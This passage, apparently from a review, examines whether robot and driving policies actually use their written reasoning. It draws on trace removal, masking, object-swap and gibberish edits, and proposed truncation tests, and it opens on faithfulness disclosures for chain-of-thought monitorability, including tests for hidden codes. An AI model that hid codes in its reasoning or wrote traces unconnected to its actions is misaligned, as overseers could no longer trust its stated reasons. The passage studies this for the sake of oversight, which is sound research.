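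Developers don't report faithfulness on a common scale. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that they publish results from a set of tests: planted cues to detect post-hoc rationalization, edits and necessity tests to detect reasoning the model doesn't use, and paraphrasing to detect hidden codes. As of November 2026, no leading developer had reported the full set. Anthropic and OpenAI had published faithfulness results but measured faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind had not systematically included such results in its safety framework reports.

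## Removing, shortening or postponing the reasoning

Writing a reasoning trace before acting makes a robot policy slow. The arm policy ECoT chooses only about one action per second on a fast data-centre chip, while a policy of the same design without a trace chooses three or four on a cheaper card. Roboticists therefore had a practical reason to ask whether they could remove the trace. Their experiments also show how much a policy needs its trace when it acts, which is related to faithfulness but distinct from it.

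### Training on reasoning, then leaving it out

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) starts from three hypotheses about why traces help. Learning to write them might improve the model's representation of the scene, because a model that has to state where a carrot is must first locate it. Traces might also act as a curriculum, in which the policy first learns the short step from "move left" to a leftward command and only later the long step from image to command. Or the extra tokens might give the network more computation per action, whatever the words are.

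To separate these effects, they trained variants of ECoT, which they call ECoT-Lite, that each keep only part of the method:

- In reasoning pre-training, the model first learns to write traces and afterwards learns to act.
- In co-training, it learns both at once but from separate examples, so no action ever follows a trace.
- In reasoning dropout, it learns from ordinary ECoT examples, some of which have the trace left out, so it can later act with or without one.
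- In scaffolding, it sees traces before some actions but never learns to write them.
- In the thinking-token variant, 100, 200 or 300 empty tokens take the place of the trace, in training and at run time.

The simulated tests used MiniVLA, a small policy with about a billion parameters, on LIBERO-90, the 90 pretraining tasks of LIBERO's mixed suite. Each of nine policies attempted every task 50 times in each of three conditions, for 121,500 trials in all.

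| Training recipe | Before acting, the policy writes | Standard scenes | Objects shifted | Objects shifted, distractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ECoT | a trace | 90.8% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning dropout | nothing | 89.4% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Reasoning pre-training | nothing | 87.1% | 67.6% | 63.9% |
| Co-training | nothing | 84.2% | 63.1% | 60.5% |
| Scaffolding | nothing | 84.1% | 65.4% | 61.3% |
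| No reasoning | nothing | 82.0% | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| 100 thinking tokens | nothing (empty tokens added) | 79.5% | 58.3% | 54.0% |

Averaged over the three conditions, full ECoT succeeded 76.6% of the time, the dropout policy 76.4%, and the policy trained without reasoning 67.4%. The dropout policy therefore kept almost all of the benefit without generating any reasoning. Chen and colleagues judged that turning its reasoning back on was unnecessary for these tasks.

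Empty tokens lowered average success by about four points, and adding more of them didn't help. This counts against the idea that traces help by giving the network more computation, and it matches what Lanham and colleagues found when they replaced a text model's trace with dots. Some recent, much larger text models benefit from filler tokens, so the result may not hold for larger policies.

Scaffolding and dropout differ only in whether the policy learns to write the trace. Scaffolding raised average success by 2.9 points over no reasoning and dropout raised it by 9.0, so most of dropout's benefit came from learning to write the trace. But co-training also teaches the model to write traces, and it added only 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that a co-trained model learns to write and to act with largely separate parameters, though they didn't examine the networks to check. If they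 are right, such a model could write a fluent and accurate description of the scene while a different part of the network computed the motion.

The result was different on real robots, where full ECoT, which wrote out its trace, beat the dropout policy by 17 points. In 444 trials on tasks like those in the Bridge V2 dataset, divided equally among four policies, full ECoT succeeded 77.5% of the time, reasoning pre-training 69.4%, dropout 60.4% and no reasoning 50.5%. Chen and colleagues think the results differ because of the variety of the data. Traces for 90 fixed tasks are repetitive enough for a model to absorb, whereas Bridge contains thousands of tasks. Without a trace, the dropout policy tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Writing down the object's position or the need to move up might have prevented these errors.

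The individual tasks fit that account only loosely. When the target stood on a raised surface, full ECoT succeeded 58.3% of the time and the dropout policy 25.0%. When the task was to move a mushroom or carrot to one side of the other, the dropout policy succeeded every time and full ECoT 75% of the time. Each of these figures comes from about a dozen trials or fewer. Full ECoT's eight-point lead over reasoning pre-training is also small enough to be chance, so even on real robots it isn't certain that a well-trained policy needs to write out its reasoning at run time.

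*Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using markers in the prompt to switch the policy between three modes: acting directly, writing a trace first, and following a trace supplied from outside. On simulated placing and stacking tasks, the same weights did about equally well acting directly and writing a trace first. Success rose when the program that had generated the demonstrations supplied the text for the moving stages of a task. The policy could therefore use a better trace, but its own trace didn't improve on what it could already compute from the image.

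### Masking DeepThinkVLA's trace

A policy can lack a reasoning trace because it never learned to write one or because someone blocks the trace at run time. Yin and colleagues tested both cases with DeepThinkVLA. In the first test, they left reasoning out of supervised training, reinforcement learning and run time, and kept the action decoder the same. In the second, the masking test, they replaced a trained policy's reasoning tokens with placeholders.

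After reinforcement learning, the full policy succeeded on 97.0% of the standard LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.5% when its reasoning trace was masked and 93.8% for a version trained without any reasoning. The 3.2 points that reasoning added don't by themselves show that the robot uses its reasoning, because 2.7 of them didn't require the policy to write anything when it acted. The pattern was the same before reinforcement learning, when the three success rates were 96.8%, 96.4% and 92.7%.

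For a harder test, Yin and colleagues changed the joint limits of the simulated arm, so that the same plan required different movements.

| Policy | Trace at run time | Usual limits | Changed limits | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, no reasoning | none | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, supervised only | written | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA, supervised only | masked | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
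| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | written | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | masked | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

π0-FAST is the policy whose weights DeepThinkVLA started from. Yin and colleagues point out that the supervised policy lost as much as π0-FAST did, and call its traces "fake reasoning" that copies the style of the annotations. Reinforcement learning cut the loss to 24.4 points, and masking then raised it to 27.7. They conclude that rewarding task success is what connects the trace to the action.

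The paper's own figures don't support that conclusion. Masking also raised the supervised policy's loss, from 32.0 to 35.9 points, so the trace helped at least as much before reinforcement learning as after it. On the long tasks under changed limits, masking lowered the supervised policy's success by 8.2 points and the reinforcement-learned policy's by 2.8. Reinforcement learning also improved success under changed limits by about eight points whether or not the trace was masked, so the added robustness apparently doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

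The masking results do support the smaller claim that the trace added about half a point under the usual limits and about four points under the changed ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy uses a coherent trace when it has one and otherwise relies on a strong association between images and movements, which works well enough until the arm's mechanics change. Alternatively, the placeholders may themselves be an unfamiliar input that does more damage when the policy is already performing poorly.

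### Acting first and explaining afterwards

Instead of deleting the trace, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, moved it. Their policy at the carmaker Li Auto gives its decision first and its reasoning second, an order they call decide-then-explain. With o for the observation, z for the trace and a for the action, as before, the policy becomes

p(a, z | o) = p(a | o) p(z | a, o)

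A trace written after the policy has chosen an action can't influence that action, though it could still accurately report the reasons for it. This order is commercially appealing because a car can stop generating after the three tokens of a navigation command and skip the roughly 130 tokens of reasoning. Lin and colleagues calculate that this makes the decision available 44 times sooner.

They tested the idea on two driving tasks. In one, the car reads signs in an underground car park and decides, for example, which way to turn for the exit. This task is scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that are right with the share of the right choices it finds. In the other, the policy outputs five points on a path towards a target and is scored by average displacement error (ADE). They also trained OpenVLA on LIBERO-90 with the annotations from ECoT-Lite.

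| Order of output | Navigation F1 | Path ADE | LIBERO-90 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 73.49 | 1.82 m | 62.0% |
| Reasoning, then action | 72.14 | 1.83 m | 67.1% |
| Action, then reasoning | 74.50 | 1.80 m | 69.2% |

Acting first did better on all three, although the evidence is uneven. The navigation gap of 2.4 points is large compared with the variation of 0.1 that Lin and colleagues report. The path gap is three centimetres. On LIBERO-90, each policy made ten attempts at each task, 900 in all, so a gap of 2.1 points could easily be due to chance. Lin and colleagues also discarded episodes in which the arm never moved, which would favour whichever policy froze more often. The 62.0% for no reasoning comes from earlier work by another team.

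A more serious difficulty is that the two policies differ in training as well as in output order. A policy that reasons first learns to choose an action given the correct reference trace, but when it drives, it must act on its own trace, which may contain mistakes it never had to handle in training. A policy that acts first chooses from the observation alone in both training and driving. Its higher score might reflect this closer match rather than any harm from reading a trace when choosing an action. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe the comparison as a structural probe.

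The paper's most useful evidence comes from a hybrid policy trained half on acting first and half on reasoning first. With identical weights, it scored 74.04 when it acted first and 71.71 when it reasoned first. This rules out a difference in weights as the cause, though the policy had still practised each order in training. The paper also announces a test in which a policy trained to reason first has to act first, which would be even more informative, but it gives no result.

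Whether the trace helped depended on the model's training. Lin and colleagues compared the same network at three stages of training. At the earliest stage, when it had learned only to connect images with language, reasoning beforehand raised navigation F1 from 63.73 to 68.89. After general driving training, reasoning lowered the score from 70.40 to 69.13, and after further training on signs and markings, it lowered the score from 73.49 to 72.14. In text models, too, some reasoning is necessary and some is not.

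### How much the decision leans on the text

Accuracy is a blunt way to measure reliance, so Lin and colleagues also measured how far the trace changes the policy's confidence in the correct output. They replaced the trace with blank padding of the same length, written z̃ here, and computed

c = log p(a | o, z) − log p(a | o, z̃)

c averaged 1.81 on navigation decisions for the policy trained to reason first. With natural logarithms, blanking the trace cut the probability of the correct decision to about a sixth. On path generation, c was only 0.09, a change of about 9%. The trace can describe the signs that determine which way to turn, but it mostly leaves out the geometry needed to place the points of a path on the road.

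The hybrid policy, which can switch its reasoning on and off, depended far less on its trace than the policy trained only to reason first, though their F1 scores were almost the same. Even when the hybrid policy reasoned first, its c was 0.31 on navigation and zero on paths. This result comes from one model on private data, but the mechanism is plausible. A policy that regularly has to act without a trace learns to manage without one, and may continue to do so when it has one. If that holds generally, reasoning dropout makes robots faster but also makes the traces they do write less informative about their actions.

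Lin and colleagues list c as zero for the policy that acts before it reasons. This value follows from the order of the output, so establishing it required no experiment.

### Why a trace can help in training and be idle afterwards

Chen and colleagues' first hypothesis is that learning to write traces improves the network's internal representation of the scene. If so, the benefit can remain when the policy no longer writes them. In most of these policies, the layers that hold this representation also compute the action, so the network can use an object's position without first writing it down and reading it back. The trace would then have served as a training signal, and writing it at run time may add nothing.

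The largest test of this idea is in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), which introduces a policy, ERVLA, and 978,743 robot trajectories with reasoning attached. ERVLA learns with reasoning dropout and writes no reasoning at run time, so run-time text cannot explain any gain over a version without reasoning supervision. On LIBERO-Plus, the harder variant of LIBERO, ERVLA succeeded 86.9% of the time, against 70.8% for that version, a gain of 16 points.

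Mazzaglia and colleagues found the same effect on a real arm with only 320 demonstrations. Their policy, acting directly, succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 41% for OpenVLA fine-tuned on the same demonstrations without reasoning. On LIBERO, reasoning data raised success from 92.1% to 93.7% when training started from a general vision-language model, but made no difference when it started from OpenVLA, which had already learned from a large amount of robot data. Reasoning annotations may partly substitute for robot data that the model lacks.

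Writing the trace at run time can even lower success. The ERVLA experiments included a policy that writes its reasoning and its action tokens in one stream, as ECoT does. Pretraining it on one annotated dataset raised success on familiar tasks in VLABench, another simulated benchmark, by one point from 38.0%. Pretraining it on four datasets lowered success by 3.6 points. The paper attributes the drop to noisy automatic labels and to mistakes in the trace that carry over into the action. When Yin and colleagues added reasoning to π0-FAST without changing how it generates actions, success fell from 85.5% to 81.3%. These drops conflict with the clear improvement that Chen and colleagues measured in policies with the same single-stream layout. Differences in base model, annotation and training could all contribute, but no experiment has yet separated their effects.

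Some parts of a trace also help more than others. In a test on VLABench without pretraining, which gave the policy one field at a time, a phrase describing the next movement raised success by 4.1 points from 19.0%, and a predicted path in the image raised it by 4.8. Stating only the goal, the plan, the subtask or the explanation lowered it by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Using all the fields together raised it the most, by 8.2 points. High-level text seems to help a policy only when the trace also links it to a movement. This is a problem for anyone who reads traces to find out why a robot acted, because the fields that give reasons were the least useful on their own.

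Lin and colleagues tested shorter traces by rewriting their training data. The new traces kept every relevant sign and marking but dropped most of the background detail and all the generic safety advice, which cut the average length from about 130 characters to 75. A policy that reasoned first with these traces scored 73.85 on navigation, up from 72.14, and its path error fell from 1.83 to 1.74 metres, below the 1.80 metres of the policy that acted first. The case for putting reasoning after the action is therefore weaker than the main comparison suggests, at least for path error. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the shorter length, since the rewriting also made the traces more logical.

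### What removal cannot settle

Removing a reasoning trace tests only whether the policy can do the task without it. A policy that performs just as well without the trace may still follow it when it is present, so a wrong trace could lead to a wrong action.

A version of Lin and colleagues' driving policy with no reasoning scored slightly higher than the version that reasons first, so the task doesn't require a trace. But when they gave the reasoning version a wrong trace, its navigation F1 fell from 72.14 to 11.84. DeepThinkVLA shows a milder form of the same pattern. Masking the trace hardly affected it on standard tasks, but replacing the trace with random text lowered success to 85.1%. In both cases, a removal test alone would have suggested that the trace had no effect on what the policy did, when it did have one.

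Success rates can also miss changes in how the robot moves. An arm might approach a bowl from the left with its trace and from the right without it, and put the bowl on the plate both times. A better test compares the motor commands the policy produces for the same image with and without the trace. Even identical commands wouldn't prove that the policy didn't use the trace, because it might follow the words "move left" when they are there and work out the same movement from the image when they aren't.

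A drop in performance is just as hard to interpret. On the real Bridge tasks, full ECoT's 17-point lead over the dropout policy suggests that writing the trace helped. It doesn't show which words helped or whether the stated explanation contributed, because object coordinates alone could account for the whole difference.

### A truncation curve for robot policies

All these experiments compare a whole trace with no trace, or one kind of trace with another. Lanham and colleagues tested partial traces in text models, cutting the reasoning off at different points and plotting how often the model still gave the same answer. None of the five robot studies discussed here includes such a curve among its main results, although the experiment would be fairly simple to run.

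A researcher would take recorded camera images and let the policy write its full trace and produce an action chunk. The policy would then receive the same images with only the first 10%, 20% and so on of that trace, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning, and produce a new chunk each time. If z(f) is the first fraction f of the trace, the curve is

D(f) = average of ‖a(o, z(f)) − a(o, z)‖

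or the average distance between the motion after a shortened trace and the motion after the full one. At f = 1 the researcher feeds back the complete, unedited trace. This re-injection control should give a distance of zero, and if it doesn't, the editing procedure is itself changing the motion. A policy that generates its motion from random noise, such as Alpamayo, would need the same noise in every run.

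With ECoT, it would make sense to cut the trace between fields, since half a bounding box is malformed text. A sharp fall in D(f) when the movement phrase appears would indicate that the motor command depends on that phrase and hardly at all on the object positions after it. If D(f) were close to zero from the start, the policy would be moving the same way however much of the trace it had. That would be stronger evidence than equal success rates that the policy doesn't use the trace, though it could still be reaching the same movement in two ways, one with the trace and one without.

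The main obstacle is that these policies were mostly trained with complete traces or none, so a shortened trace is unfamiliar input and might change the motion for that reason alone. Training the policy on randomly shortened traces would solve this, but results from the hybrid driving policy suggest that such training could weaken the policy's reliance on its text, which is what the test is meant to measure. A safer control is to give the policy an equally short piece of a trace from a different scene. If the policy's own fragment brings the motion closer to the full-trace motion than the fragment from the other scene does, the fragment's content is responsible.

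The curve would also need a closed-loop version, in which the policy attempts whole tasks with every trace cut at the same fraction of its length, because the next action chunk can correct a small error in the current one. The changed joint limits would be a good setting for this test. On the standard tasks, DeepThinkVLA loses so little when its entire trace is masked that the curve would be nearly flat however the policy used the text.

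## Replacing the reasoning with wrong or corrected text

Removing a reasoning trace can't show whether a policy follows the trace when it has one, so researchers also change what the trace says. In the robot version of Lanham and colleagues' inserted-mistake test, they rewrite the object, position or next step in the trace, keep the camera input unchanged and record what the arm does. Two teams tried this on DeepThinkVLA in 2026. One found that success depended heavily on which objects the trace named, while the other found that success hardly changed whatever the trace said.

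### Human corrections to ECoT

Zawalski and colleagues used the method to correct traces. A person commented on ECoT's mistakes, the trace was rewritten to reflect the comment, and the policy acted on the new trace. With one rewrite per attempt, success on the hardest tasks they evaluated rose from 32% to 80%. The instruction was already correct, as Trinh, Azam and colleagues point out in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), so the rewriting fixed errors in ECoT's own reasoning.

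A gain of 48 points would be very unlikely if the trace had no effect on the motion. But a correction also adds new information. If the trace calls a hammer a screwdriver and a person corrects it, that person has identified the object for the policy, and the arm may then do better than it could with any trace the policy wrote itself. The experiment therefore shows that text can direct ECoT's arm, but not how much the arm relies on the text ECoT normally writes. Hard tasks also leave the most room for improvement, since a correction can't add much when a policy already succeeds nine times in ten.

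### Swapping object names in the instruction and the trace

Trinh and colleagues asked which text DeepThinkVLA follows when its instruction and its trace name different objects. Their program replaces each object name in a text with another from a list of 29 and leaves the other words unchanged. "Turn on the stove" can become "turn on the cream cheese box", and a trace about the stove's knob then describes a knob on the cream cheese box. The program works on both short commands and long traces, so the team could corrupt either text or both.

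The policy attempted each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks 60 times in each of four conditions. In one, the instruction and the trace were both intact. In another, the policy wrote its trace from the correct instruction, and the program swapped the object names in the trace before the policy chose its motion. In a third, the policy received a corrupted instruction and wrote its trace from that, so both texts named the wrong object.

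The remaining condition paired the corrupted instruction with a correct trace. Before each action chunk, the policy ran with the correct instruction and the current camera images. Trinh and colleagues kept the trace from that run and discarded the motion, then gave the policy the same images, the corrupted instruction and the saved trace. The arm carried out the resulting motion. The correct instruction could therefore influence the arm only through the words of the trace.

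| Average success | Correct trace | Corrupted trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 97.3% | 76.5% | 20.8 points |
| Corrupted instruction | 59.3% | 11.5% | 47.8 points |

Supplying the correct trace raised the success rate from 11.5% to 59.3%, even though the instruction was still wrong. An attempt counted as a success only if it achieved the original goal. The camera images in LIBERO-Goal are compatible with all ten goals, so with the instruction corrupted, only the trace identified the original one. The replacement couldn't have helped if the trace's content had no effect on DeepThinkVLA's actions or only repeated information in the images. Success rose on all ten tasks, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the trace made no difference.

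The motion therefore depended on the content of the trace, at least when the instruction was wrong. The experiment can't show which part of the content the arm used, because the correct trace named the right objects and described the right movement. The experiment also removed a misleading trace and supplied a correct one at the same time. Trinh and colleagues note that a corrupted instruction with an empty trace would separate these two effects, but they didn't run that condition.

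Recovery varied widely between tasks. Success rose from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack, even though the policy managed that task 91.7% of the time with both texts intact.

The editing procedure may also have affected the numbers, because it duplicated the markers that open and close the trace, which normally appear only once. As a re-injection control, Trinh and colleagues fed the policy its own unedited trace at a single moment in one task. The first motor command changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of its largest movement component. They didn't measure the effect on success over whole attempts. The duplicated markers could account for some of the 20.8 points lost when only the trace was wrong, but they can't explain why the arm moved towards the right goal, since they carry no information about the goal.

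### A forecast of near-complete recovery

Before testing the correct trace with the corrupted instruction, Trinh and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the trace, and not the instruction, tells the policy which object to act on. A correct trace should then undo almost all the harm from a bad instruction. They predicted that success would end up 5 to 15 points below the 97.3% achieved with both texts correct, but it ended up 38.0 points below. The correct trace had restored

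(59.3 − 11.5) / (97.3 − 11.5) = 0.56

or 56% of the lost success. The team had also decided in advance that a shortfall at least as large as the loss from corrupting the trace alone would refute the hypothesis. That loss was 20.8 points, so the hypothesis failed by a wide margin. Without the forecast, an improvement on every task might have passed for evidence that the trace does nearly all the work.

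They had also expected a bad instruction with a good trace to do less harm than a bad trace with a good instruction. Instead, the bad instruction caused a loss of 38.0 points and the bad trace a loss of 20.8. They treat this comparison as descriptive because ten tasks gave too little statistical power for a useful test. The two corruptions also weren't applied in the same way, since the program chose new replacement names for the trace in every attempt but kept the same corrupted instruction for each set of 20.

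The shortfall makes sense because DeepThinkVLA's action slots attend to the instruction as well as to the trace, so a wrong instruction can affect the arm directly. Some of the 38 points may instead come from the duplicated markers, or from contradictory texts confusing a policy that was trained on matching ones. Trinh and colleagues suggest rewording the instruction with synonyms, which would change it without contradicting the trace.

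### Similar success with correct, wrong and missing traces

Karnik and colleagues edited DeepThinkVLA's traces but kept the instruction correct. They ran the same 100 episodes of the harder LIBERO-Plus tasks in every condition. In one condition, they replaced the policy's trace with one that correctly described the scene. In each of four others, they reversed a single kind of claim. For example, "is now holding" became "is now not holding", and "grasp" became "release". If a trace contained no claim of that kind, they left it unchanged. Of the last two conditions, one used gibberish as the trace and the other used no trace.

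| Trace the policy acted on | Success | Difference in points (95% interval) | Gripper commands that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – | – |
| Corrected | 89% | +3 (−2 to 8) | 19.1% |
| Claims about holding reversed | 87% | +1 (−4 to 6) | 26.7% |
| Object identities changed | 87% | +1 (−5 to 7) | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | +2 (−3 to 8) | 24.2% |
| Next action reversed | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.8% |
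| Gibberish | 90% | +4 (−1 to 9) | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.6% |

The policy did no worse with false, meaningless or missing text than with its own trace, and an accurate trace gave no detectable advantage over gibberish. The edits did change the motion, however, with gripper commands differing from the original run in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited action chunks.

Editing the next action in the trace affected the gripper slightly less than gibberish did, though it should have had a larger effect if the policy had been following the trace's meaning. Karnik and colleagues also measured how much closer the gripper came to the task's target object. No edit changed this detectably, and the largest average change was 1.3 millimetres. They conclude that the text influences the motion but doesn't steer it in the direction the words imply.

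The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for some edits than for others. If the policy had followed a trace naming a different object, the arm should have stayed farther from the original target, but it didn't. An arm following a "release" trace, however, might come just as close to the object as one following a "grasp" trace, so distance is weak evidence of whether the policy followed the "release" edit. The gripper figures are also hard to interpret, because they compare commands from two separate runs. If any small disturbance makes the arm arrive slightly earlier or later in one run, the fingers will close at a different moment, and many commands will differ even if the policy didn't respond to the meaning of the text. The similar rates for accurate, reversed and missing traces are consistent with this.

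Corrected traces could also have prevented at most 14 failures, because the policy already succeeded in 86 of the 100 episodes. In a separate check, DeepThinkVLA's own traces identified objects correctly 94.4% of the time, and most of their mistakes were about whether the robot was holding something and what to do next. Karnik and colleagues were therefore mostly correcting information other than the object names that Trinh and colleagues restored.

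### Where only language fixes the goal

The two experiments used different mixtures of tasks. Trinh and colleagues ran their main test on LIBERO-Goal because its shared scene gives no clue to the task. They had earlier corrupted traces in all four LIBERO suites, leaving the instruction correct, and found that performance fell far more on LIBERO-Goal than on the others. They argue that a trace matters most when only language specifies the goal, because a policy can ignore a wrong word if the scene already shows it what to do.

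Experiments on policies that write no trace support the premise. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction and measured how often the policies still did the right task. The table shows their results for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, and π0.5, a relative of π0-FAST.

| Suite | Loss from a corrupted trace, DeepThinkVLA | Success with no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT | Success with no instruction, π0.5 |
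|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 19.3 points | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 6.2 points | 83.2% | 68.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 4.7 points | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 3.2 points | 98.2% | 56.6% |

The LIBERO-Goal loss here is 19.3 points, not 20.8, because the team later rebuilt its software and repeated the measurement. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on LIBERO-Goal 10% of the time, the score a policy would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. On the other suites, it succeeded at least 83% of the time.

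LIBERO-Object shows that the rule depends on what the policy has learned as well as on the task. Each of the ten tasks has its own scene, so a policy can learn which grocery item to put in the basket in each scene and ignore the instruction, even though the instruction is meant to specify the item. OpenVLA-OFT evidently learned this almost perfectly. LIBERO-Spatial has a similar shortcut, because the arrangement of objects differs from task to task.

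Across the four suites, the higher OpenVLA-OFT's success rate without an instruction, the smaller the loss from a corrupted trace. This supports the rule, but four suites are few and the figures come from different policies. π0.5 doesn't fit the pattern on LIBERO-Object, and a third policy, π0, scored no more than 28% on any suite without an instruction. Nobody has published DeepThinkVLA's success rate without an instruction, so it isn't certain that it takes these visual shortcuts.

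Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested policies when the instruction and the scene indicated different tasks. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified it, but in 0% when the scene's layout identified a different task. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene gave almost the same result, 98% and 0%, so it had learned to use language in one setting and ignore it in the other. π0.5 followed the conflicting instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither task in 42%. How completely a policy ignores redundant text therefore seems to depend on its training. These results concern instructions, but a reasoning trace that repeats what the scene already shows is redundant in the same way.

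A third reasoning policy gives the rule some direct support. *CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a small policy that writes a plan once per attempt and a brief status note before each action chunk. It succeeded in all 20 test attempts on both LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal. With an empty plan, success fell to 80% on LIBERO-Spatial and 40% on LIBERO-Goal. With a plan for a different task, it fell to 75% and 35%. The loss was much larger on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the goal, as the rule predicts.

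Lee and colleagues conclude that the plan's content matters to the motion. But a contradictory plan caused only one more failed attempt per suite than an empty one, so most of the harm may have come from the absence of the expected plan. They explain the gap between the suites by saying that LIBERO-Goal tasks require an ordered series of steps, while the spatial tasks are closer to one reach and one placement. This is less convincing than the shared-scene explanation, because most LIBERO-Goal tasks are also a single action, such as turning on a stove.

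### A wrong trace beside a correct instruction

Karnik and colleagues never corrupted the instruction, so they didn't repeat the test that produced the 47.8-point recovery. The two teams' results conflict only when a wrong trace accompanies a correct instruction. In that case, Trinh and colleagues found a loss of 20.8 points on LIBERO-Goal, less than half the effect the trace had when the instruction was wrong. A correct instruction apparently protects the policy from much of the harm a wrong trace can do.

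This fits the rule about language and the scene. The policy has to get the goal from somewhere, and it relies more on the trace when the other sources fail. An ordinary robot, however, has a correct instruction and a trace that usually agrees with it, so applying the 47.8 points to normal use would overstate how much the trace matters.

Some policies follow the trace even when the instruction is available. Trinh and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2026) that gave several policies traces that did not match their instructions. One policy, GraspVLA, did the task in the trace in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none. The policies differed in which text they followed, so neither DeepThinkVLA result generalises to all robot policies.

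Karnik and colleagues found no loss, which their use of a correct instruction only partly explains. A correct instruction should have made the effect smaller than 47.8 points, but Trinh and colleagues still measured a loss of 20.8 points with one.

### Different edits

Of the four kinds of claim that Karnik and colleagues reversed, only those about object identity correspond to the object swap. Trinh and colleagues found the swap the most damaging of the several corruptions they compared, so reversing a claim about position or grip would probably have done less harm in their experiment too. The swap is therefore best compared with the condition in which Karnik and colleagues changed the objects' identities, where the success rate was 87%, against 86% with the original trace.

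Even those two edits may not be equivalent. Before every action chunk, Trinh and colleagues' program replaces every object name it recognises, including the destination and any landmarks. It draws the new names from all four LIBERO suites, so they usually refer to objects absent from the LIBERO-Goal scene.

A wrong object name in the trace may be harmless if that object isn't in the scene, because the arm has nothing to reach for. Trinh and colleagues inspected recordings of five attempts to turn on the stove with a corrupted trace. The arm succeeded in the three attempts where the trace named something absent (a basket, a moka pot and a carton of milk). In the other two, the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm reached for it and failed the task. Five attempts at one task are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, the average loss of 20.8 points combines many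 harmless edits with fewer very damaging ones.

The extra objects in LIBERO-Plus should, if anything, make a wrong trace more likely to mislead the arm. If DeepThinkVLA follows the names in its trace, it is surprising that wrong traces cause no loss there.

### Sample size

Karnik and colleagues could have missed an effect because they ran 100 episodes per condition, compared with 600 for Trinh and colleagues. Trinh and colleagues found an average loss of 8.4 points across the four suites, roughly what one would expect in an even mixture of tasks. Karnik and colleagues say their intervals limit any true effect to about 10 points in either direction. By these figures, the two results are compatible.

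The individual intervals, however, all exclude a loss of 8.4 points. The one that extends furthest toward a loss, for changed object identities, runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. That interval is approximate, since its width corresponds to only about nine episodes changing outcome, five for the better and four for the worse.

The comparison also depends on the mixture of tasks. Karnik and colleagues divide the 1,509 episodes of their full LIBERO-Plus evaluation almost equally among the suites, but give no breakdown for the 100 episodes in this experiment. If those included no LIBERO-Goal tasks, the expected loss would be 4.7 points, just inside the interval. With about 25 of them, it would be close to 8.4. Sample size can therefore explain the whole disagreement only if LIBERO-Goal tasks were almost absent, or if Karnik and colleagues' edit was milder than the object swap.

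A larger experiment supports the null result for corrections. When Karnik and colleagues steered the policy towards more accurate traces over all 1,509 episodes, it succeeded in 78.3% of them, against 78.9% without steering. This suggests that more accurate traces give DeepThinkVLA no large benefit when its instruction is correct, but it provides little evidence about the effect of wrong traces.

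### The disagreement that remains

The teams' results also differ for nonsense text, where object names can't explain the difference. In Yin and colleagues' test, random text lowered DeepThinkVLA's score by about 12 points. Karnik and colleagues report a rise from 86% to 90% with gibberish, and their interval excludes a drop of more than one point. The teams may have used different kinds of nonsense, but the size of the gap suggests that something else in the set-up also matters.

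The results may differ because of the version of the policy. Karnik and colleagues used the version produced by reinforcement learning, while Trinh and colleagues say they used the released checkpoint, which may or may not be the same. The benchmark may also matter. LIBERO-Plus changes what the cameras show, and a policy that fails mainly because it misperceives the scene may respond differently to its text. The procedure for inserting the text could matter too. Karnik and colleagues report no separate re-injection control, and Trinh and colleagues' control covered a single moment.

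The teams could test these explanations by applying both kinds of edit to the same policy on the same LIBERO-Goal tasks, with correct and corrupted instructions. The baseline should be a re-injection control that covers the whole attempt. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) offers another useful control, comparing each edit that changes the meaning with a paraphrase that keeps it. If a paraphrase disturbs the motion as much as a false statement does, the policy is reacting to unfamiliar wording.

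The experiment should also record which object the arm reaches for, because a success rate counts picking up the wrong object and dropping the right one as the same failure. If the arm reaches for whatever object the edited trace names, the policy is following its text. If the arm only becomes clumsier, the wrong text is just disturbing the policy, and a person who corrects the trace shouldn't expect the robot to do what the correction says.

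## Rewording and scrambling the reasoning

If a wrong reasoning trace only makes a policy clumsier, the policy is sensitive to the trace's text but not to its meaning. Rewording the trace and scrambling it are two ways to tell these two kinds of sensitivity apart.

If a policy follows the meaning of its reasoning, it should move as before when the reasoning is paraphrased, but differently when the words are scrambled, because scrambling destroys most of the meaning.

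| | Scrambling leaves the motion alone | Scrambling changes the motion |
|---|---|---|
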